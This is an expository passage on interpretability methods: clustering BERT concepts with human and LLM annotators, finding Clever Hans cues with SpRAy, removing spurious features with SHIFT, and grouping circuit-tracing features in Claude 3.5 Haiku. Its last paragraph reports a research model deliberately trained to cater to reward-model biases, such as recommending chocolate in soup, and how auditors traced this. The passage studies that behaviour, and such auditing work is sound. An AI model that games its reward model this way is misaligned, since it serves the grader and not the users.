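People can also guide a clustering after the algorithm has finished, by judging, naming or merging the groups it formed. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, tiny by current standards. At each of its 12 layers, it represents every word of a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The list also depends on the other words in the sentence.

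Researchers often test BERT's representations of words for categories that linguists already use, such as nouns and verbs. Dalvi and colleagues object that this approach finds only what the researcher thought to look for. They clustered the words first and then asked people what the words in each cluster had in common.

### From news text to 1,000 clusters

The clustering had four steps:

1. Draw 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million tokens, from news published in 2018.
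2. Drop function words such as "the", words that occur only once, and words that occur more than ten times. This leaves about 210,000 tokens.
3. Run the sentences through BERT and record each remaining word's list of numbers at every layer. If BERT splits a word into pieces, average the lists for the pieces.
4. Sort the words into 1,000 clusters by hierarchical clustering, separately for each layer.

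Dalvi and colleagues reduced the amount of data because this type of clustering compares every item with every other, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 items. As a result, the clusters contain only fairly rare words.

They used Ward's criterion, which merges the two clusters that add least, when joined, to the total squared distance between items and their cluster means. Merging clusters of m and n items adds mn/(m + n) times the squared distance between their means. In the four-answer example, joining A and B (the two answers about medicines) adds 2, while joining A and C (the two refusals) adds 18, so Ward's criterion also starts by grouping the answers by topic.

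Dalvi and colleagues set the number of clusters at 1,000 themselves, after two standard methods for choosing it gave unreliable results. They wanted few clusters to have more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. The average cluster has about 210 tokens.

### Two questions for the annotators

Annotation is expensive, so three annotators judged only a random 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to two questions:

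- Meaning: is the cluster meaningful?
- Merging: can this cluster and its sibling form a meaningful group together? (A sibling is the cluster that shares a parent with it in the tree.)

Annotators counted a cluster as meaningful if its words had something in common, whether in meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence. They then gave each meaningful cluster one or more labels that ran from general to specific, such as *semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey*. The list of labels started empty and grew with each round of annotation, and annotators could reuse labels from earlier rounds.

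The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. Since the sample was random, the share among all 1,000 is probably between 84% and 90%. The annotators rejected the other 36, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that BERT may have learned relations between words that people can't recognise. An auditor who discards the rejected clusters could therefore miss some of what BERT has learned.

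The final list has 174 labels, or 183 according to an appendix. Of the 174 labels, 152 are about meaning, 11 about spelling, 10 about word form and one about position in the sentence. Annotators had instructions to consider meaning first, so this mix reflects the instructions as well as BERT.

### How far the annotators agreed

Dalvi and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance much as the ARI does. The correction matters because someone who answered "yes" to every meaning question would be right about 87% of the time but have a kappa of about 0. The kappas are 0.61 for the meaning question and 0.64 for the merging question, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

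However, these figures compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, not with the other annotators. Each annotator's own vote presumably influenced that answer, which would inflate the agreement. On the meaning question, annotators matched the consolidated answer 91.7% of the time on average. Dalvi and colleagues do not state how they settled disagreements to reach that answer. If all three annotators judged every cluster and the majority decided, one annotator was outvoted on about a quarter of the clusters. Two annotators would then agree on about 83% of clusters. Because so many answers are "yes", that gives a kappa of only about 0.2.

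### What the answers change

Answering "yes" to the merging question works like a must-link constraint added after clustering. If each cluster has 210 tokens, one answer puts 44,100 pairs of tokens together. The annotators approved 142 of the 187 merges they considered, or 75.9%. The original clusters remain as subgroups, so a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones can sit inside a larger cluster of rock bands.

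The merging question is also more limited than a must-link, because annotators can only join siblings, which the tree already places under one parent. In the four-answer example, the tree pairs A with B and C with D. An annotator could accept or reject those pairs but would never be asked about A and C as a pair, so no set of judgments could group the answers by whether they refuse.

The annotator's answer to the meaning question doesn't change which words are in a cluster. A "yes" leads to a label, and a "no" rejects the whole cluster. If a cluster held the names of 200 hockey players and ten politicians, the annotator could label or reject it but could not remove the politicians' names.

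### What the clusters contained

Many clusters were finer than standard linguistic categories. Two sibling clusters contained decimal numbers, with percentages in one and sums of money in the other. Other clusters contained places in Germany, sea animals, and characters from *Game of Thrones*.

Some clusters suggested bias. One combined words for female relatives, such as "Moms" and "Granny", with jobs such as "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence that praised welfare staff for good administration and had nothing to do with women. Other clusters grouped people's names by ethnic or religious background, even where the sentence didn't indicate it. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for predicting loan repayments, for example, should not rely on such associations.

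These clusters show that BERT represents the words in them similarly, which gives an auditor something to test but does not prove that any decision is unfair. To find out whether a loan system treats applicants differently, an auditor would have to change the names on otherwise identical applications and compare the results. The clusters also come only from news text, and the same part of BERT can seem to have different meanings in different datasets, an effect known as an interpretability illusion.

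The labels can also help find the neurons that represent a concept. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier on the annotated clusters and used it to label almost a million more words, keeping only labels assigned with at least 97% confidence. In a preliminary experiment with these words, 19 neurons were enough to represent Muslim names, compared with 74 for people in general. The two counts come from different datasets, so the comparison is only rough.

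### Reusing existing labels

Labelling a cluster of adverbs by hand wastes annotators' time, because software can already recognise adverbs. In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) built a platform where annotators answer the same two questions but see suggested labels first. The platform tags the words in the data with existing linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, and gives a cluster a category's label if the two match well enough. People can then concentrate on clusters that don't match any existing category.

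The number of clusters that match a category depends on the definition of a match. In the BERT study, a cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to that category. By this rule, 297 of the 1,000 final-layer clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. Each of the other eight types of category matched at most 96.

A threshold like this can mislead an auditor, for instance by leaving a cluster unlabelled when it spans two narrow categories. One cluster held singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. A person sees the connection immediately, but neither "singular noun" nor "plural noun" reaches 90%. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

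An automatic label can also be correct but too general. The clusters of percentages and sums of money both match "cardinal number", which hides the difference between them. An auditor who accepted "noun" as the label for the cluster of female relatives and domestic jobs would miss the possible bias.

With a 90% threshold, up to 21 tokens in a cluster of 210 can lack the tag, and an auditor who reads only the label won't know about them. Lowering the threshold would label more clusters but allow more exceptions, so the auditor still has to look at the words.

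### Language models as annotators

Even with suggested labels, people can annotate only a small fraction of the clusters. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT to label them instead. They again formed the clusters by hierarchical clustering, and released a dataset of 39,000 labelled concepts, about 140 times as many clusters as the three annotators had judged. They report that ChatGPT's labels were accurate and richer in meaning than the labels people had written.

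*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) found something similar for models that process computer code. Senior computer science students with Java experience labelled 500 clusters, and a user study then compared their labels with an LLM's. The LLM's labels were often more consistent and expressive, though this doesn't show that they were correct.

LLMs can also explain a cluster in relation to a particular input. The method in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) finds the cluster behind a model's decision on a sentence, then asks an LLM what the cluster and the sentence have in common. This saves the user from interpreting a list of words, which may require specialist knowledge. However, the LLM is given only the words or sentences, so its explanation may be plausible without being the reason for the model's decision.

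### Guessing the model's decision from a word cloud

One way to test a cluster is to ask whether people can use it to predict what the model did. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, ran such a test for their method, CLVQ-VAE. The method learns 400 vectors that act as cluster centres. For each word, it takes the representation from a lower layer of the model, adjusts it slightly, replaces it with one of the nearest centres, and uses the result to reconstruct the representation at a higher layer. Training minimises

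‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 ‖z − e‖²

where y is the higher-layer representation, ŷ the reconstruction, z the adjusted lower-layer representation and e the chosen centre. The left-hand term favours groups that help to predict what the model computes later. The right-hand term keeps words close to their centres. As in k-means, each centre also moves towards the average of the words assigned to it. Nobody labels or groups any words during training.

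For the human test, Garg and colleagues chose 19 film-review sentences that a model had classified as positive or negative, about half of them wrongly. They found the word that contributed most to each decision and made a word cloud of the cluster it belonged to. They did this once with CLVQ-VAE and once with ordinary hierarchical clustering. Fourteen people then guessed the model's decision from the word cloud alone, giving 266 guesses per method.

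| | CLVQ-VAE | Ordinary clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's decision | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 8.44 | 5.98 |

Including the model's mistakes makes the test more informative. If a cloud only reflected whether the review was actually positive, people would match the model about half the time. A score of 78% suggests that the CLVQ-VAE clouds reflected the model's decision even when the model was wrong.

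The result is less certain than it would be with 266 independent guesses, because everyone judged the same 19 sentences and mostly gave the same answers. A score of 78% is about 15 of the 19 sentences, and 54% is about 10. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 1% of the time, so CLVQ-VAE probably does better than chance. Its lead over ordinary clustering is only about five sentences, all from film reviews.

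The kappas also show that people can agree and still be wrong. With ordinary clustering, their guesses from the clouds agreed fairly well but were right little more often than chance. With CLVQ-VAE, they agreed so closely that most of the wrong guesses must have been shared, so nearly everyone probably guessed wrong on the same few clouds. So high agreement among annotators, as in the BERT study, doesn't establish that a label explains the model's behaviour.

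*Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, an article by Garg, Yu and Sajjad for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes how such clusters can explain a model's mistakes. One review praised an actor's impersonations. The model linked it to a cluster of words such as "parody" and "fake", and classified it as negative. Another review was unenthusiastic, but the model classified it as positive after linking it to "fine", "decent" and "adequate".

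The article also reports that removing one concept reduced accuracy by up to 93%, and that a model could no longer recognise a positive review. Garg and colleagues removed the concept's direction from each sentence's representation and measured the accuracy of a separate classifier that took the result as input. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. A classifier that could not distinguish positive from negative reviews would be right about half the time, so the removal reversed most answers and did not erase the information. The effect was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, where accuracy fell by between 1.6% and 13.3%. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five and ordinary clustering in three.

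### Labels that play no part in the grouping

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, keep labelling completely separate from clustering. They compare how nine language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, organise words across layers and stages of training. For each layer, they take 100,000 tokens and use UMAP to compress each token's representation to 50 numbers while keeping neighbours close together. The HDBSCAN algorithm then groups tokens that lie in dense regions and leaves the rest unclustered. In the median layer, only 45% of tokens were in clusters.

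An LLM then names each cluster from its most frequent tokens, some example contexts and the tokens the model predicts next. Specht and colleagues treat the names as hypotheses for a person to inspect. Unlike in the BERT study, that person's answers can't merge two clusters, so their knowledge can't correct a bad one. Wrong names don't affect the scores that compare layers and models, because those scores don't depend on the names.

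Other results in the study do depend on an LLM's judgement. In a separate prompt, the LLM sorts the clusters into semantic, syntactic, mixed and unclear without seeing their names or layers, so an error in a name can't carry over. In Qwen3-8B, 53.2% of the clusters were syntactic, 39.8% semantic and 7.0% mixed. These add up to 100%, so almost none were unclear, whereas the people who judged BERT's clusters rejected 12.9%. HDBSCAN may have produced cleaner clusters by leaving out tokens that fit nowhere, but an LLM that finds a meaning in any list of words would give the same result. An auditor could check for this by mixing in groups of randomly chosen words and counting how many the LLM calls unclear.

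## Finding and removing a misleading cue in a classifier

The BERT cluster that joined female relatives with domestic jobs suggested a bias, but it couldn't show whether any decision depended on it. This is easier to check in a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a few categories, because an auditor can remove a suspected cue and see whether the assigned category changes.

A misleading cue correlates with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to it elsewhere. Researchers call reliance on such a cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal this reliance, because the test data usually come from the same collection and contain the same cue.

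### Relevance heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design, and the other was a deep neural network. Both recognised horses well.

To find out how, they made relevance heatmaps, which give every pixel a score for its contribution to the classifier's output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, the relevance of unit i is

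Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, suppose a "horse" score of 10 consists of 6 from unit U and 4 from unit V. U received 2 from a pixel in the corner of the photograph and 1 from a pixel on the horse, so its 6 splits into 4 for the corner pixel and 2 for the horse pixel. V received 1 from the corner pixel and 3 from the horse pixel, so its 4 splits into 1 and 3. Each pixel has a total relevance of 5, and the two add up to the original 10.

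The neural network's heatmaps of horse photographs highlighted the horse and rider. Some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, which is a line of text added to the photograph.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups for a person to inspect:

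1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering to them.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

In the earlier example of four answers about medicines and passwords, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.49, 1.82 and 1.87. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters.

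SpRAy clusters heatmaps because the photographs themselves would form groups by whatever they look like, including details that the classifier ignores. In the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four ways of recognising a horse:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- a source tag in a wide photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

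The source tag appears in two clusters, probably because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position and the tag's position varies with the shape of the photograph. A person has to recognise that both clusters show the same cue and decide which clusters are a problem. Hurdles are also a misleading cue for horses, since a classifier that relies on them will make mistakes on photographs of people running a hurdles race.

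Planting a cue makes it possible to test the method, because the right grouping is known in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such a test with handwritten digits, in which half the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model classified by colour from those it classified by shape. The study also notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other algorithms.

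### Cutting and pasting the source tag

A heatmap is an estimate, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag directly. When they cut it out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. This shows that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognise those horses. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, that classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

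The neural network also had a misleading cue. It is better evidence that clustering was necessary than the source tag, which individual heatmaps had already revealed. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing anything wrong, but SpRAy found large eigenvalue gaps for aeroplanes, and in one of the clusters the network was relying on the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

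### From horses to medical images

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the result of the spectral analysis as a two-dimensional map, on which a person can pick out clusters by eye. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), by Pahde, Wiegand, Lapuschkin and colleagues, applied SpRAy to skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Some of the misleading cues were already in the data, such as rulers beside malignant skin lesions and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers added others, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view in 20% of the melanoma images.

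The researchers clustered the melanoma images separately, since clustering images from several diagnoses together might only sort them by diagnosis. Clustering the pixel heatmaps revealed the black circle, which is always in about the same place, but not the rulers. Rulers can lie anywhere in an image, so the images with rulers were scattered across the map. The researchers then took relevance scores from a layer inside the network and kept only the highest score for each channel, wherever in the image it occurred. This removed the information about position, and both the rulers and the circle formed clusters.

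An expert still needs to review unusual clusters. Pahde and colleagues note that a cluster may stand apart because the model is using a valid but rare medical sign. A misleading cue can also be common enough to look normal. When the researchers added noise to half the heart recordings for one condition, the affected recordings formed a clear cluster, but it was so common that it looked like normal behaviour. An auditor who inspects only the outlying clusters would miss a cue like this.

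The researchers then use the cluster the expert chose to find more images with the cue. They train a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on images with the cue from those on images without it, which gives a direction h in the space of activations. They score every other image x by hᵀa(x), where a(x) is its list of activations, and a person checks the highest-scoring images. They correct the labels, recompute h and repeat. Pahde and colleagues found rulers and pacemakers in the highest-scoring images labelled as free of them, so the original group had been incomplete.

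One way to remove the cue is to subtract this direction from the activations while the network runs:

a′(x) = a(x) − λ(x)h

Here λ(x) sets how much to subtract, for example enough to bring the image to the average of images without the cue. Pahde and colleagues tested this on clean images and on images where they had added the cue to every category. The removal methods they tried all improved accuracy on the images with the cue. But even with a version that edits an image only under certain conditions, such as when it seems to contain the cue, a gap remained:

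| Images and planted cue | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 87% | 60% |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays, added brightness | 81% | 76% |

The gap for skin images suggests that the network still used the circle after the edit, although the circle may also contribute to the gap by covering part of the picture. Editing every image left accuracy on clean endoscopy images at only 83%, probably because the direction h also carried information that the network needed. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage.

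### SHIFT: sorting a classifier's features by hand

All these methods need examples with and without the cue, which is impossible if the cue and the correct answer always occur together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created such a case from short professional biographies. Their training set held only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. They aimed to produce a classifier that relies on profession, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

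They built classifiers on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, by training a simple final layer on the models' activations. Their method for correcting these, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
2. Read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
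4. Optionally, retrain the final layer on the same biased training set.

In step 1, a feature's contribution is the change in the classifier's error when that feature is set to zero. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from the slope of the error. If the error falls by 0.2 for each unit of a feature's activation, and the activation is 3, then setting the feature to zero should raise the error by about 0.6. The slope can change between 3 and 0, so they averaged it over ten points in that range.

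This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, few enough for a person to inspect. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, so 12 Pythia features and 3 Gemma features remained. The person sorts features into two groups and doesn't need to know beforehand that the misleading cue is gender.

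### Accuracy before and after removal

Marks and colleagues measured the effect on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They scored each classifier's answers against profession and then against gender. A good classifier should score close to 100% on profession and close to 50%, which is chance, on gender. The worst-group figure is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

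| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
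| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT never used that data. The concept bottleneck is an existing method that lets the classifier use only a text's similarity to a list of chosen concepts. On Gemma, it did better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

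Accuracy differed between groups. Profession and gender give the same answer for male professors and female nurses but opposite answers for the other half of the test set, so the accuracy for each half can be calculated from the two overall accuracies. On female professors and male nurses, the original Pythia classifier was right about 24.5% of the time, SHIFT raised this to 84.5%, and retraining raised it to 91.1%. For Gemma, SHIFT raised accuracy on this half from 35.8% to 74.5% but lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.6% to 77.5%. So the features removed from Gemma carried useful information besides gender, or removing them disrupted the rest of the model. Retraining brought accuracy on male professors and female nurses back up to 97.4%.

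The comparison with random features is easy to pass. An SAE has thousands of features, most of which probably have little effect on how biographies of professors and nurses are classified, so removing 55 at random would rarely matter. A harder test would remove 55 of the 67 features selected in step 1, regardless of what they mean.

The comparison with features chosen using labels is more informative. A program used the labels in the balanced set to find the 55 or 43 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Human choices made by reading the features worked nearly as well, giving the same accuracy on profession for Pythia and 4.8 points lower accuracy for Gemma.

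Neurons worked much worse. Marks and colleagues gave up judging them by hand because they could interpret essentially none. Even when a program used labels to choose the neurons, Gemma's accuracy on profession fell slightly, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped identify the profession.

### What a successful removal leaves open

Removing a group of signals tests whether the group matters to the output. It doesn't test whether the group is complete. Suppose an invented classifier adds up three signals,

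score = 3g + h + 2p

and answers "professor" if the score is positive and "nurse" if it is negative. Both g and h are +1 for men and −1 for women, while p is +1 for professors and −1 for nurses. A female professor scores −3 − 1 + 2 = −2, so the classifier calls her a nurse. If an auditor finds g and removes it, she scores −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct. A male nurse now scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is also correct. On a balanced set, the classifier is right about profession every time and matches gender half the time, exactly the result the auditor hoped for.

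But the classifier still uses h, which determines the answer whenever a biography contains little about the person's work. A female professor with a p of only 0.4 scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the classifier again labels her a nurse. To find h, the auditor would have to test biographies like hers.

SHIFT is incomplete in a similar way. Some features in Gemma are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret these features, so they left them in place, even though they can have large effects on the output. They also kept the part of the model's activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct, which nobody can label.

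A good result for the whole group is also only weak evidence about each feature in it. If a few of the 55 Pythia features were relevant to profession, the benefit of removing the others could hide the harm from removing these few, and retraining could make up for that harm. An auditor could look for such mistakes by restoring the features one at a time.

Accuracy also doesn't settle whether a classifier should use a cue. Marks and colleagues built their test set so that gender is useless for predicting profession, which assumes that a classifier shouldn't use it. Few people would object to that, but pacemakers are a harder case. People with enlarged hearts are more likely to have them, so a classifier that ignores pacemakers could be less accurate on a hospital's own patients but better at recognising an enlarged heart from its shape. The right choice depends on what the hospital wants the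 classifier to do. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that feature labels may vary between annotators and between tasks.

Editing the input, as in the source tag test, avoids some of these difficulties. Cutting out the tag removes it from everything the classifier computes, so the auditor doesn't need to list every signal that responds to it. But this works only if the cue is easy to isolate. Someone can cut a line of text from a photograph, but changing the pronouns in a biography may leave other signs of gender, such as the name of a women's college. SHIFT can remove the influence of those signs if the SAE has features for them and the person recognises what the features mean. SHIFT also changes the classifier itself, whereas a classifier that relies on tags will still do so after the tag is cut from a photograph.

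### Replacing the person with an LLM judge

SHIFT needs a person to judge features for every classifier, which makes it hard to repeat across many SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the features instead. For each feature, the model received five texts that activated it and five words that it promoted, then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept from 0 to 4.

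The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves to compare with the judge's scores. Agreement, measured as kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had already adjusted the instructions after looking at the disagreements. The judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a connection. Missing a connection can do harm in SHIFT, because a profession feature with a score of 0 looks irrelevant and becomes a candidate for removal.

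Karvonen and colleagues also found that the misleading cue can change with the model. These are the best results they obtained with any SAE:

| Model and professions | Profession, before → after | Gender, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, professor or nurse | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia, architect or journalist | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
| Gemma, professor or nurse | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
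| Gemma, architect or journalist | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

The Gemma classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the researchers reversed the task and removed profession to improve the prediction of gender. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier had relied mostly on gender. Training details can cause this difference, as Karvonen and colleagues report that the number of examples per training step affected how strongly a classifier used each cue. The reversed task is a reasonable test of an SAE, but it no longer resembles an audit, in which someone has to decide which cue is wrong.

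They then tested the method without the LLM judge. A program trained another classifier to predict the unwanted cue, then removed the features that contributed most to that classifier's predictions. Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made little difference to which SAEs scored best. This doesn't show that its judgments of individual features were right.

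*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, adopted the version without a judge to avoid the judge's cost and possible bias. It calls the test Spurious Correlation Removal and gives each SAE the score

S = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended property. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' hand-picked features score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma without retraining. The automated test needs labels for the unwanted cue, however, and SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has them. An auditor who can already label biographies by gender has less need of a method for discovering that gender is the problem.

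The test also ranks SAEs unreliably. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, comparing 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one whose features were exactly the true ones. When the test removed ten features, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect SAE. When it removed 500, scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the SAEs matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score worse. In SAEs trained on a real model, the score with 500 removals fell during training. Chanin advises against using the test.

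The fixed number of removals may explain part of this. If an SAE has one exact feature for gender, removing that feature is enough, and the other 499 removals can only damage something else. A less accurate SAE might spread gender over many features, so fewer of the removals would damage something else. Chanin didn't test human judges, so his results don't show whether people would choose better. But a person using SHIFT doesn't have to remove a fixed number of features and can remove only those that seem irrelevant.

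## Grouping the parts of a circuit by hand or by their descriptions

In SHIFT, a person judges separately whether each feature is relevant to the task. An auditor who wants to know how a model arrived at an answer also needs to know how the features affected each other. An attribution graph shows this for a single output, but it has so many parts that people have to group them before they can read it.

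### Building the graph

The method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. The transcoder's features can then replace the neurons. For a given prompt, the method builds a graph with a node for each prompt token, each likely next token, and each active feature at each token position. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

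An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how strongly s feeds into t on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented case, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a "capital" feature with an activation of 2 both feed a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5. They contribute 2 and 1, so its input is 3. The arithmetic is this simple because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the graph shows what information reached a position but not why the model moved it there.

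About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program therefore ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and drops the weakest. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often still remain.

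Many of the remaining nodes have nearly the same role. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and letter cases. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit, a supernode. Sometimes only a group of features represents a concept. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

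### Grouping by hand: the Dallas prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model answers in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or has only memorised a link between the two cities.

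To group the features, they look at three kinds of evidence:

- The texts that activate a feature most. If these all mention Texas, the feature goes with "Texas".
- The words a feature promotes or suppresses. A feature that promotes "Austin" goes with "say Austin".
- The features it connects to. This helps most in the middle layers, where features are more abstract.

In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote the answer, both directly and through "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to the answer, so the model seems to use the two steps and a shortcut at the same time.

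The right group for a feature depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government. Law is irrelevant to this prompt, so the feature goes in the "Texas" group, but it might belong elsewhere in a prompt about courts. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" in a group about Jordan, because its response to Jordan was what mattered there. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They call their own grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether it is coherent.

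Manual grouping is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but needs more time to test it. This estimate covers only the cases where the method works, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, similarly quotes about two hours per prompt for an experienced person.

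### Testing the groups by steering

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before they steered any of them, so they couldn't adjust a group to fit the result. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

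Steering experiments provide stronger evidence when they measure effects further along the circuit, especially on the model's answer. An edge already records the direct effect of one feature on another, so steering is almost bound to confirm that effect. A weak effect may mean that a group is missing some members. In the acronym example, inhibiting the group that promotes A as the next letter had little effect at first, partly because the group contained only one feature, and the researchers had to steer it five times as hard.

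An auditor who relies on steering alone can also miss a second cause. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to cater to known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Inhibiting the group of features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed that features for ordinary recipe matters, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly than that group did. The researchers conclude that training had also created a direct link between recipes and chocolate.

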